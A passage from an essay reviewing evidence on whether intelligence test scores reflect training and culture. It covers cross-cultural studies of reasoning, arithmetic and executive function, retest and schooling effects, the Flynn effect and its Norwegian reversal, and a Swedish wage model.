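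Translation makes these studies harder to interpret. Many English speakers would call a child who helps without being told "responsible" rather than "intelligent", so part of the finding comes from translating *n'glouèlê* as "intelligence". The answers also don't show whether helpful Baoulé children reason well, which researchers can find out only by giving people tasks.

### Syllogisms, sorting and copying

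The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, when the government was pushing villagers into collective farms and opening schools. He published the results only decades later, in a book translated into English as *Cognitive Development* (1976). In one task he told people that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many villagers who could not read refused to draw the conclusion. They said they had never been there and could speak only of what they had seen. More of them reasoned as Luria expected when the premises were about things they knew.

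He also showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which three belonged together. The expected answer leaves out the log, because the others are tools. Of 26 illiterate peasants from remote villages, 21 grouped objects by how people use them together and objected that a saw is no good without something to cut. All 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped them by category.

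Luria took this as evidence that schooling and collective work had changed how people think, and James Flynn later used the interviews to help explain why test scores have risen. But the peasants' answers were reasonable. Someone who declines to describe bears in a place they have never visited is applying a sensible rule about testimony, and villagers in 1931 had good reason to be careful about what they told officials from the city. The groups also differed in age and in their relationship with the new authorities, so the results can't isolate the effect of school.

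A later experiment suggests that the peasants could have made the inference. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dias, Roazzi and Harris, who found that unschooled adults did much better on syllogisms when the experimenter presented the premises as facts about an imaginary world. That small change removes the conflict with what people know or don't know about the real world. If this change is enough, the peasants had the ability but had not agreed to reason from the premises alone, as schoolchildren do every day without noticing.

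In the 1960s, Michael Cole and John Gay worked with the Kpelle, rice farmers in Liberia. They gave unschooled adults cards showing shapes that varied in form, colour and number, and asked them to sort the cards in three different ways, one after another. Everyone understood the task and managed the first sort. But Kroupin and colleagues recount that 35% never made a second sort, despite unlimited time and explanation, and 84% never made a third. In the Western populations that psychologists usually study, children can re-sort flexibly by about age five.

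The same researchers found tasks on which the Kpelle did better than Americans. Kpelle adults were more accurate at estimating how many cups of rice a container held, and better at sorting leaves by plant. A psychologist who had started with these tasks might have concluded that Americans had trouble with quantity and classification. In a well-known story from Cole's group, Kpelle farmers kept grouping objects by use, putting a knife with an orange because it cuts the orange. They said a wise man would do it that way. When an exasperated experimenter asked how a fool would do it, they made neat piles of food, tools and so on. The story is an anecdote, not a measured result, but it shows that people can be able to give the expected answer and still think it the worse one.

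Robert Serpell's *How Specific Are Perceptual Skills?* (1979) makes a cleaner comparison because it kept the problem the same and changed only the material. Serpell asked eight-year-olds in Lusaka, Zambia, and Manchester, England, to copy patterns. The English children did better with pencil and paper. The Zambian children did better with wire, which boys there bend into toy cars. The two groups did about equally well with clay, which was familiar to both.

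The clay result shows that neither group was generally worse at perceiving and reproducing a pattern. It also shows how European and American tests, which ask children to copy with a pencil, could mislead unintentionally. On that version alone, the Zambian children would have seemed to have weaker perception. Serpell's findings do not, however, show that perceptual ability is only practice with materials. Some children in each city may have copied better than others in every medium, and comparing averages would not reveal this.

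### Arithmetic in the market and at school

The case is stronger when the same people succeed at a calculation in one place and fail at it in another. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann tested five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost, and the children got 98% of 63 problems right. On a later formal test with the same kinds of problems, the children got 74% of the word problems right but only 37% of the bare sums.

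One boy's method helps to explain the gap. Asked for the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, he knew that three cost 105, added another three to reach 210 and built up to 350 from there. He didn't use the school rule of adding a zero to multiply by ten. He kept track of coconuts and their prices at every step, whereas the school procedure works on written digits and has little to do with what they stand for.

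Sternberg mentions a similar finding among American women who could compare prices in a supermarket but failed equivalent problems in a classroom, so the pattern isn't limited to poor countries. Still, five children is a very small sample, and the most thorough test of their result came forty years later from India. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Undercover buyers asked each child for unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child had to calculate the two prices (16 and 21 rupees), add them to get 37, and give 163 rupees in change from a 200-rupee note.

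In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children got each transaction right by their second attempt, mostly in their heads. About half also solved made-up sales with unfamiliar goods, so they had not simply memorized prices. Yet only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit in a standard Indian school test, although nearly nine in ten had stayed in school through the grade that teaches it. Reading the problems aloud didn't help, and only 3% solved a new division problem presented this way.

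The researchers also tested schoolchildren in Delhi who had little or no experience of selling. These children were better at school arithmetic, but on a pretend market stall with toy goods they made many more mistakes than the real sellers made at work. The results from Delhi look like this:

| Problem | Pen and paper | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale (real for market children, pretend for schoolchildren) | Allowed | 96% | 63% |
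| Imagined sales, average of five | Allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | Allowed | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division | Allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about shopping, first attempt | Not allowed | 36% | 1% |

In the word problem in the last row, a boy called Vishal goes shopping with 200 rupees. A kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90, and he wants 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The child has to work out how much money he will have left (137 rupees). The result of 36% against 1% is the most striking in the paper, but it depends on taking away pen and paper. With paper and unlimited time, schoolchildren solved nearly all the imagined sales, and did better than the market children. So they could apply arithmetic to shopping, but they could not hold several steps in their heads, and their written methods were very slow. Each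 child wrote an average of 102 numbers on the sheets, and about one in six relied heavily on tally marks or other ways of counting up, which schools teach in the first grade.

Market children used shortcuts. For example, they found 11 × 43 by adding 43 to 10 × 43, and they sometimes rounded subtotals to the nearest 5 rupees. These shortcuts rely on the same base-ten structure as the written methods taught in school, which the children had only half mastered. As the problems became less like their own trade, the children switched from shortcuts to the school methods. When the problems involved goods they sold themselves, 4% used paper, compared with 58% for sums without any context.

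Banerjee and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations. Paying market children for right answers made no difference. Asking the market questions first lowered the stress the children reported but did not improve their subtraction. Suggesting that they imagine an abstract sum as a sale did not help either. If the problem had been only nerves or an unfamiliar format, one of these changes should have helped at least a little.

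The 95% and higher figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers gave children a second chance and accepted answers that a seller had rounded, as is normal in Indian markets. The pretend stall was new to the schoolchildren and may have distracted them. The samples were not random, and stallholders presumably don't let children who can't add handle the money. The market children's school results matched those of ordinary pupils nearby, which suggests that stallholders had not picked the children who were best at school arithmetic, but they could still have picked those who were quick at mental arithmetic.

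Even so, the study supports a specific version of the training claim. Both groups had learned arithmetic, but a test in either format would have badly underestimated one of them. This is not direct evidence against a general ability, because nobody disputes that people learn multiplication, and the quickest sellers may also have been the quickest at school sums. But if a general ability exists, it had not enabled these children to transfer their skills from one format to the other, even after years of practice in both places.

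### Herbal knowledge in a Kenyan village

Correlations show whether the same individuals do well at both kinds of task. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) reports some from a village in western Kenya, where Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children aged 12 to 15. Most children there have parasitic infections at any given time, and on average they use their knowledge of herbal medicines once a week to treat themselves or others. The researchers asked the children to identify these medicines and say where they come from, what they treat and how much to take. The children also took a matrix test of fluid reasoning and vocabulary tests in English, the language of school, and Dholuo, the language of home.

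Scores on the herbal test did not correlate with fluid reasoning, and they correlated negatively with crystallized knowledge. Children who knew more about herbs tended to know fewer words, even after the researchers controlled for family wealth and status. The negative correlation surprised Sternberg, who had expected none. His explanation, which relies on two anthropologists in the team, is that most families expect their children to farm and see little use in schooling, so children put their time into local knowledge or schoolwork, and rarely both.

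That explanation weakens the case that the result refutes g. If families steer children towards one kind of knowledge or the other, quick learners will know many herbs if they learn at home and many words if they learn at school. A general ability to learn could help children learn either without producing a positive correlation between the two. To detect that ability, researchers would have to compare children who had spent similar amounts of time on each.

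But the same explanation also challenges the view that g arises independently of society. Sternberg suggests that Western test scores correlate partly because Western schools teach every child a broad mixture of subjects at once. Where children learn one trade from an early age, as they have in much of the world for most of history, the skills need not develop together. Kaufman similarly suggests that schooling produces some of the positive manifold, and the Kenyan data are one of the few direct checks on this idea.

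The Kenyan results come from only 85 children. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.21 and 0.21, so the study could have missed a weak positive link. Illness alone could also produce a negative correlation between test scores and knowledge of remedies, although the researchers did not propose this explanation. Sternberg found in Jamaica that children with parasites did worse on tests than healthy children, and a Kenyan child who is often ill may have more occasion to learn the remedies.

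Critics also doubt that the herbal test measures intelligence, since it looks like a test of facts. Sternberg accepts the resemblance but argues that all intelligence tests, including matrix tests, measure some kind of developing expertise. Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, rejects the theory of practical intelligence behind the study and says that its main empirical claims rest on "the illusion of evidence enhanced by selective reporting of results". She is criticizing the theory as a whole rather than this village study in particular. Even if she is right, the children's scores still show that locally important knowledge can be unrelated to performance on a matrix test.

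### Executive function without schools

Executive function is the mental control that people need to hold information in mind, resist a habit or switch between rules. Psychologists have usually not thought of it as something people learn, like arithmetic or knowledge of herbs, and many researchers assumed that it develops in much the same way everywhere. Some of the tasks used to measure it closely resemble items in intelligence tests. Binet, for example, had children repeat digits, and Terman had them repeat digits backwards.

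Kroupin and colleagues gave standard executive function tasks to four groups of children and teenagers: 76 in Britain, 73 Tsimane in Bolivia, and two groups from the Kunene region on the border of Namibia and Angola. The Kunene groups came from the same set of closely related peoples, but the 70 children in one attended good schools and the 64 in the other had never been to school. The Tsimane children attended school but often shared no language with their teachers.

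In a card task, the child sorts pictures by one feature, such as colour, and then has to switch to another, such as shape. Nearly all British children could switch by the age of five. Among children over ten, none of the British group and one of 41 schooled Kunene children kept sorting by the first rule, compared with six of 31 Tsimane children and seven of 20 unschooled Kunene children. At least nine in ten children in every group had shown they could sort by the first rule.

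The memory results are harder to attribute to an unfamiliar game, because all the children understood that they had to repeat a list of ordinary words. In Britain, 27 of 76 children recalled more than four words, compared with only seven of 207 in the other three groups combined, who were older on average. Four items may be about the limit of human working memory without techniques such as silently repeating a list, and Kroupin and colleagues think people may not develop those techniques unless something like school demands them. When asked to repeat the words in reverse order, every British child and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could reverse at least two. The paper's figures for the other groups are inconsistent, but many of those children could not do the reverse task even after as many as four explanations.

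Kroupin and colleagues don't rule out that these children are somewhat behind in their development, perhaps because of poor nutrition or stress, but they think this cannot be the main explanation. If it were, many unschooled ten-year-olds would have less mental control than British five-year-olds, even though the ten-year-olds look after livestock and younger siblings and gather food and firewood. The argument is convincing, but it does not prove that school is the cause. The Kunene children were not randomly assigned to attend school, and the British children came from families who had volunteered for a science event at a university.

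Jesse Niebaum, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, reanalysed the data in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts* (Niebaum, 2026) and found that the tests reflect more than the effects of school. Scores rose with age in all three groups outside Britain, including the one with no schooling. Within the two schooled groups, children who did better on the tasks tended to do better in mathematics and reading. When Niebaum controlled for years of schooling, nearly all the correlations were still positive, though only six of 18 were statistically significant.

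Scores rise with age among unschooled children, which is good evidence that something other than lessons improves performance. The correlations between scores and schoolwork are weaker evidence for a general capacity. Kroupin and colleagues argue in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (2026) that mathematics and card sorting both involve handling arbitrary rules, so they may share a skill that schools cultivate. A better test would be whether the scores predict how well a child herds cattle. Kroupin and colleagues knew of no research that relates performance on these tasks to how well people do in life in societies without universal schooling.

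Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*. They argued that Western tasks do not validly measure executive function elsewhere, so low scores there mostly confirm a known problem with the tasks. Both sides agree that the raw scores are a poor guide to mental control in Kunene, but they disagree about whether the failures are worth studying. In their reply, Kroupin and colleagues gave the example of a Himba child who herds today but may start school next year. A herding task would reveal more about her present abilities, while a school-like task would reveal more about the demands she may soon face. They also accepted their critics' view that executive function can be partly universal and partly culture-specific.

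### Missing abilities and unfamiliar tasks

A low score can mean that someone lacks an ability or that the task fails to bring it out. The Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that preschoolers in rural Pakistan refused to take instructions from a talking puppet, which researchers use in the United States because children there find puppets friendly. Marking those children as unable to follow rules would clearly be wrong. Most cases are less obvious, so researchers need some way to distinguish a missing ability from an unsuitable task.

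One way is to teach people the task and test them again. Sternberg and his colleagues did this with 358 schoolchildren near Bagamoyo, Tanzania, using a sorting task, reasoning problems and a game of Twenty Questions. Between the two rounds, the children had five to ten minutes of instruction on each test. They improved more than a comparison group of 100 children who took the tests twice without instruction. More importantly, their ranking changed much more. Their first and second scores correlated at only about 0.3, compared with 0.8 in the other group, so the first test accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in the second, rather than 64%.

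A few minutes of instruction can't have given these children a new reasoning ability, so the first test must have largely measured something else, probably how used they were to being tested. The second score predicted performance on other mental tasks better than the first did, which suggests that instruction had made the test a better measure and that the second score didn't just reflect who picked up the tricks fastest.

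Brief help does not always work, however. Hints about abstract sums did not help Banerjee's market children, and the unschooled Kunene children understood the word lists but still remembered fewer words. These children lacked a skill, not just familiarity with the task, but they did not necessarily lack the underlying capacity. A person who has never learned to rehearse a list will recall fewer words than someone with an equally good memory who has. This violates measurement invariance, because two people with equal ability have different expected scores, so a difference between the groups' averages is weak evidence about memory itself.

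The usual remedy is to adapt the tests, which can mean more than translating them. In *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)*, Obradović, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) present a bank of items that researchers can adapt to local conditions, which they tried in seven countries. Kroupin and colleagues illustrate a limit of adaptation by reversing the roles. Suppose a Himba psychologist considers herding a basic test of the mind, because it requires a person to watch the animals, the weak ones among them and the landscape all day. Children in Boston do very badly with live goats. They do much better when the psychologist designs a herding video game for them, but the game still measures herding skills, which Boston children have little reason to acquire.

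The example is imaginary, but a 2019 study that Kroupin and colleagues cite found something similar. Mostly unschooled adults did better than schooled Westerners on a test of mental flexibility that was less arbitrary than the usual ones. Neither version is obviously the right standard. A general factor can still appear within such populations, as Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham found in data from 31 non-Western countries, but it describes how people rank within their own population. Comparing the Himba with Bostonians would require tasks whose demands are common to both ways of life, and the usual tests seem to rely mostly on demands common in schools.

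## Training, schooling and rising scores: evidence from experiments and cohorts

The Tanzanian children whose scores rose after a few minutes of instruction had little experience of tests. People who grow up with tests also improve with practice, though the gains are usually modest. Schooling raises scores too, and for most of the twentieth century each generation outscored the one before. These findings support some form of the training claim, but they don't show whether people became better at reasoning or only better at tests.

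### Practice, coaching and matrix puzzles

As many as a quarter to a half of applicants for jobs and courses take ability tests more than once, so personnel psychologists have closely studied how retesting affects scores. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies with more than 134,000 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 points on the IQ scale. Gains were larger when people were also coached and when they retook the same form of the test.

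Gains can be larger in real selection. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* reports that candidates who came back scored half a standard deviation higher on a cognitive test, which would be 7.5 IQ points. Among candidates with the same passing score, those who had reached it at the first attempt later did better academically. Second-attempt scores therefore seem to exaggerate ability somewhat. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs, whose scores rose at the second attempt and again at the third. But among those who eventually got in, the ones who had needed more attempts did better in training, perhaps because they were more persistent.

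In *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, Jan te Nijenhuis and his colleagues (2007) examined whether practice gains are gains in g, the general factor. Subtests differ in their g loading, which is how strongly each one correlates with g. If practice raised only g, the subtests with the highest loadings should improve most. The researchers combined 64 studies in which people took the same tests twice, and found that subtests with higher loadings improved less. After corrections for statistical artefacts, the correlation between a subtest's g loading and its gain was −1.00, and they concluded that the gains contained no g.

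This conclusion is stronger than the method allows, because the correlation depends on which subtests gained most, not on the size of the average gain. Suppose three subtests have g loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and practice raises g enough to add 4, 3.5 and 3 points to them. Practice also teaches tricks that add 0, 1.5 and 3 points. The total gains are 4, 5 and 6 points, which correlate at exactly −1 with the loadings even though g has risen. Still, taking a test twice seems unlikely to make anyone much better at thinking in general, and the weaker academic results of second-attempt candidates suggest that it doesn't.

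Matrix puzzles are a more serious test of the training claim, because psychologists use them to measure fluid reasoning. A typical puzzle is a three-by-three grid of abstract symbols with the last cell empty. The symbols follow rules. For example, the rectangles in the first two cells of a row might add up to those in the third, while a line rotates from cell to cell. There are few enough rules that someone could teach them.

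*Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video* (Schneider, Becker and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which people who had watched such a video scored higher. Part of an ordinary matrix score therefore depends on whether a person knows what kinds of rule to look for. This can matter a good deal to applicants for psychology degrees in Germany, where the main admission test contains 20 matrix puzzles, about 16% of its items (Weber, Jelen and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*).

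The scores were still meaningful after the video. The correlations that Schneider and colleagues used for comparison were about 0.55 in one experiment and 0.40 in the other, and they were no weaker among people who had learned the rules. Someone who knows the rules still has to work out which ones apply and keep track of several at once. In earlier research that Weber and colleagues describe, people who jumped to another rule before finishing the current one tended to do much worse (a correlation of −0.54). A teacher could presumably show people how to avoid this too, so the rest of the task may also depend partly on training.

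### What a year of school adds

The American army's figures could not show whether school had raised men's scores or high scorers had stayed in school longer. An experiment would require taking randomly chosen children out of school a year early, which no government would allow. Researchers instead look for rules that give similar children different amounts of schooling for reasons unrelated to ability.

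School-entry rules are one example. Suppose a country admits children in September if they have turned six by the end of August. A child born on 31 August starts a year before a child born on 1 September. If both take a test the following summer, only the older child has had a year of school, although they are a day apart in age. Children born just before the cut-off should be no brighter on average than those born just after it, so a jump in scores at that date estimates the effect of the year in school. The method is less reliable if many parents get round the rule, for instance by holding back children who seem immature.

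Reforms of compulsory schooling work in a similar way. Norway raised the minimum from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, but different areas made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) explains that this let Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compare young men who had to stay in school with others who could still leave. If scores rose more in areas that had just made the change than in areas that had not, the extra schooling was the likely cause. Brinch and Galloway estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year, based on military tests that more than 100,000 men took at about age 19.

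Magnus Carlsson and his colleagues studied young Swedish men who sat the army's tests on nearly arbitrary dates, so some had spent more days in school than others of the same age. *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills* (Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues, 2022) reports that 100 extra school days raised vocabulary scores in that study by 0.112 standard deviations, but that there was no evidence of a gain in logical reasoning. A Swedish school year has about 180 days, so the vocabulary gain is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points, a year.

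The largest summary of this research is a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, it covers 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. The table compares its main results with the Norwegian and Swedish ones.

| Source of the estimate | Gain for one extra year, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| School-entry cut-offs (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob) | 5.23 |
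| Longer compulsory schooling (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob) | 2.06 |
| Higher education, allowing for an earlier score (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob) | 1.20 |
| Norway's reform (Brinch and Galloway) | 3.7 |
| Swedish test dates, vocabulary (Carlsson and colleagues) | about 3 |
| Swedish test dates, logical reasoning (Carlsson and colleagues) | no gain detected |

The figure for higher education is the least certain. Universities have no comparable birthday cut-off, so researchers compare people who had the same score at an earlier age but then got different amounts of education. But any single score includes some luck. If two people have the same score and only one goes on to university, that person is more likely to have been unlucky on the test day, and would tend to score higher next time even without further study. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*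 allows for this and finds a smaller benefit of higher education.

The estimates for basic schooling are much harder to explain away, since a birthday or the date of a local reform has little to do with a child's ability. Bright people may also stay in school longer, as the army psychologists thought. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants as another kind of natural experiment and found that education and intelligence affected each other to a similar degree. It estimated that a year of education raised intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points.

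It is less clear which abilities school improves. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in every broad category of ability they examined, whereas the Swedish gain was limited to vocabulary. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* gives reasons to expect either result. Schools mainly aim to teach knowledge and particular skills, so crystallized abilities should benefit first. But school may also teach strategies that help with memory and reasoning, as the word-list results in Kunene suggested, or strengthen those abilities by making pupils use them more.

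Ritchie, Bates and Deary tried to separate g from specific skills in 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at 70. People with more education had improved more than their early scores predicted, but direct effects on particular skills fitted the data better than an effect through g. The study could not rely on a reform or birthday rule, so people with more education could also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Together with the Swedish result, it suggests that more education may raise a person's total score without making that person better at everything the test covers.

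### Scores that rose for a century

In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that average scores had been rising for decades. The usual estimate of this "Flynn effect" is about 3 IQ points a decade, though Winter and colleagues mention gains of 7 or 8 points in some countries. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek's 2015 meta-analysis found average rises of 4.1 points a decade for fluid reasoning, 3.0 for spatial tests and 2.1 for crystallized knowledge. At 4.1 points a decade, scores would rise about 20 points in fifty years, so an average person would then have an IQ of about 120 by the original norms.

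Fluid reasoning scores rose fastest, which is surprising because those tests are supposed to depend least on what people have learned. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, note that genetic change between generations is far too small to explain the rise. Something in people's surroundings must have changed, and possible causes include schooling, nutrition, smaller families, less lead in the blood and more familiarity with tests.

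Flynn thought that modern life had taught people to look at the world through "scientific spectacles". Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone a century ago might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the test gives credit for saying that both are mammals. Luria found the same contrast in Central Asia, where unschooled peasants put the log with the saw. In Flynn's view, earlier generations had less reason to classify things or to reason about imaginary cases, but they were not dull, and people became good at this kind of thinking once school and work required it.

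Flynn's explanation fits the large gains on abstract puzzles, but better nutrition could have produced some of the same gains by improving brain development. If so, part of the rise would be a real improvement in reasoning that training did not cause. Both explanations could be right, and it is hard to separate their effects using only a trend in average scores.

Wicherts and colleagues tested whether five intelligence tests were measurement invariant across generations, meaning that they measured the same abilities in the same way. They rejected full invariance in all five comparisons. Some subtests had become easier or harder in ways that changes in the underlying abilities could not explain. Average scores can therefore change even when people's abilities don't. For example, a vocabulary test can become harder because its words go out of fashion, and a puzzle can become easier because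 similar ones appear in children's magazines.

Te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, tested whether Flynn effect gains were largest on the subtests with the highest g loadings. Across samples with a total of 16,663 people, they found a correlation of −0.38 between gains and g loadings, so the gains tended to be somewhat larger on subtests with lower loadings. Like the correlation for practice gains, this one does not show whether g rose by some smaller amount.

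Giangrande and colleagues used a more informative model that estimates the rise in a common factor and then checks whether each subtest rose by more or less than its loading implies. They had repeated scores from 1,187 twins in and around Louisville, Kentucky, who took the tests at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. The gains were not strictly proportional to g loadings. Scores on puzzles and other non-verbal tasks rose more than verbal scores when the researchers compared successive versions of the test, but verbal scores rose slightly more when they compared children born in different years. So the familiar rule that fluid reasoning gains most may depend on how researchers measure the change.

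### Norway's falling scores

The rise has since slowed or reversed in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Some of the best evidence comes from Norway, whose army has tested most young men since 1954 on matrices, word similarities and arithmetic. Their average scores rose until the mid-1990s and then fell.

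One explanation for falling scores is that less able parents have more children. Immigration could also lower the average without making anyone's children less able than they would have been. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) tests such explanations by comparing brothers among men born from 1962 to 1991. Brothers have the same parents, so changes in which families have children should not produce a decline from an older brother to a younger one. The study found the rise, the turning point and the decline in scores within families too.

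*Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, an account of the study on TheScienceBreaker, reports that the trends within and between families coincided fully after statistical adjustments. It adds that less able men had fewer children than others. This is strong evidence that something in the environment changed, although it doesn't identify what. However, *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* (2025) describes several American studies in which much of the Flynn effect arose between families. The two findings are compatible if some families' circumstances improved faster than others', but the Norwegian pattern may not hold everywhere.

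The newest Norwegian analysis, *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025), found that matrix scores drove the rise up to 1993, while word and arithmetic scores drove the decline. Neither trend matched a change in one general factor. The decline may therefore mean that young Norwegians know fewer of the old test's words and do less calculation by hand, with little change in how well they reason.

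The test has stayed only roughly the same, although Nordmo and colleagues describe it as unchanged. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, mention that the army modernized the arithmetic questions in the 1960s and made them multiple choice in the 1990s, the decade in which arithmetic scores began to fall. They also warn that ability may really have declined even if a change in how the test works affected scores. If young people can no longer do arithmetic that their parents could, they have lost a skill, whether or not g has also declined.

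Some people blame smartphones and AI for falling results. In the newspaper column *Are we getting dumber?*, Lowry (2026) calls the 2025 results of an international test of 15-year-olds "the Flynn effect in reverse". Average reading scores in wealthy countries had fallen by nearly 30 points in a decade, equivalent to about a year of schooling. The drop is large, but the test measures school achievement, and Norway's decline began before smartphones existed.

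Direct evidence on attention also does not show a collapse. In *No Age of Inattention*, Pietschnig and three colleagues (2026) compared Austrian adults tested between 2000 and 2004 with similar adults tested in 2025. Selective attention, the ability to pick out what matters, improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The ability to ignore interference hardly changed, and sustained attention may have declined by 0.27 standard deviations. These small changes in different directions fit gains and losses in particular skills better than a general rise or fall in intelligence.

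### Swedish pay and Swedish skills

Flynn's explanation implies that people develop the skills their society demands. The stronger value claim is that economic rewards matter most. Hermo and colleagues, who are economists, tested this idea with records of nearly all Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975. At 18 or 19, the men took the same two 40-question army tests, whatever their year of birth. One required them to draw conclusions from statements full of negations and conditions, and the other to find synonyms. Tax records show their later earnings.

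Hermo and colleagues expressed each score as a percentile among men born in 1967. They then estimated how much more a man earned over his working life for each extra percentile point in one skill, when the other skill stayed the same:

| | Logical reasoning | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, men born in 1975 against 1962 | +4.4 points | −2.9 points |
| Extra earnings per point, men born in 1962 | about 0.48% | about 0.16% |
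| Extra earnings per point, men born in 1975 | about 0.40% | about 0.09% |
| Change in average score if the payoffs had not changed (model) | +2.8 points | +3.0 points |

The payoff to reasoning fell, but the payoff to vocabulary fell much further in proportion. A point of reasoning was worth about three times as much as a point of vocabulary to men born in 1962, and more than four times as much to those born in 1975. If time and effort are limited, families and schools had a growing reason to spend them on reasoning, so the improvement in reasoning can fit the value claim despite the lower payoff.

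The model makes this precise. Everyone starts with an endowment, and then the child, parents and school divide a fixed budget of effort between the two skills so as to maximize lifetime earnings. Shifting more and more effort into one skill brings smaller and smaller gains. Average skills then follow this equation, where σ measures how readily people shift effort when payoffs change:

ln(reasoning ÷ vocabulary) = σ × ln(reasoning payoff ÷ vocabulary payoff) − ln(reasoning cost ÷ vocabulary cost)

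The records contain the skills and their payoffs, but not how hard each skill is to acquire, which is the cost term in the equation. Hermo and colleagues therefore assume that neither skill became easier to acquire relative to the other over the whole period, so the cost term cancels out in a comparison between men born in 1962 and men born in 1975. Average reasoning rose from the 47.9th to the 52.3rd percentile and vocabulary fell from the 50.7th to the 47.8th, which raised the left side of the equation by about 0.148. The log of the payoff ratio rose by a little under 0.39. Dividing 0.148 by that rise gives a σ of 0.383, so a 10% rise in the relative payoff to reasoning raises its relative level by just under 4%.

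Given σ, the model estimates that if the payoffs had stayed at their 1962 level, reasoning would have risen by 2.8 points instead of 4.4, and vocabulary would have risen by 3.0 points instead of falling. The changing payoffs therefore account for 1.6 points of the rise in reasoning, or 36.8% using unrounded figures, and for more than the entire decline in vocabulary.

These results depend heavily on the assumption about how hard each skill is to acquire. Carlsson's finding suggests that this assumption may be wrong, because the men born in 1975 had spent 0.4 years longer in school, which should have made vocabulary easier to acquire. If all of that extra schooling was unrelated to pay, the share of the rise in reasoning explained by the payoffs increases to 53.5%. Better nutrition may have helped reasoning more than vocabulary, which would lower the share. The share would also be lower if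 vocabulary scores fell because the words became dated, and it would be 22.7% if vocabulary had not really declined.

A second assumption is that the other things employers pay for, which the two tests don't measure, are related to a man's endowment in proportion to its market value. When Hermo and colleagues added an interview rating of non-cognitive skills, the share fell to 26.2%. Choices such as which birth years or ages to include mattered less, giving shares between 29.4% and 46.5%.

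The model also assumes that people respond to the ratio of the payoffs. If they had responded to the difference, the result would probably have changed a lot, because the difference barely moved: 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32 for men born in 1962, and 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31 for those born in 1975. Hermo and colleagues find it intuitive that people would move effort away from a skill that had become almost worthless. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores and earnings whether families thought this way, and few parents in the 1970s could have known what a good vocabulary would earn their sons in 2010.

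Parents and schools may not have needed such exact foresight, since they could have followed a general impression of what mattered. Hermo and colleagues surveyed 716 Swedish parents and found that those with younger children put more emphasis on logical thinking and less on remembering facts. Words about reasoning became more common in the national curriculum relative to words about knowledge, and employment shifted slightly towards jobs that rely on reasoning. But the parents' memories of what their own schools had emphasized showed no clear trend.

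The study partly supports the value claim. Pay seems to have influenced which tested skills Swedes developed, but in the main estimate other factors account for more than three-fifths of the rise in reasoning. The study covers only Swedish men, and wage returns to skills differ between countries. It also offers some evidence that tests don't follow the market closely, since the army kept testing vocabulary even though vocabulary had come to add very little to pay once reasoning was taken into account.

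### Why a trainable score can still rank people

Tests can rank people consistently even if practice, schooling and perhaps even wages change their scores, because a change that affects everyone equally leaves the ranking as it was. Suppose three pupils would score 90, 100 and 110, and a year of school adds 4 points to each, giving 94, 104 and 114. The average has gone up, but the order, the gaps and the correlations with other measures are the same.

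The Swedish model has this feature. Men born in the same year face the same payoffs and make the same investment, so all the differences between them come from their endowments. Yet the average can rise or fall from one year to the next. (An endowment here is whatever a person starts with, which may include access to good schooling as well as ability.)

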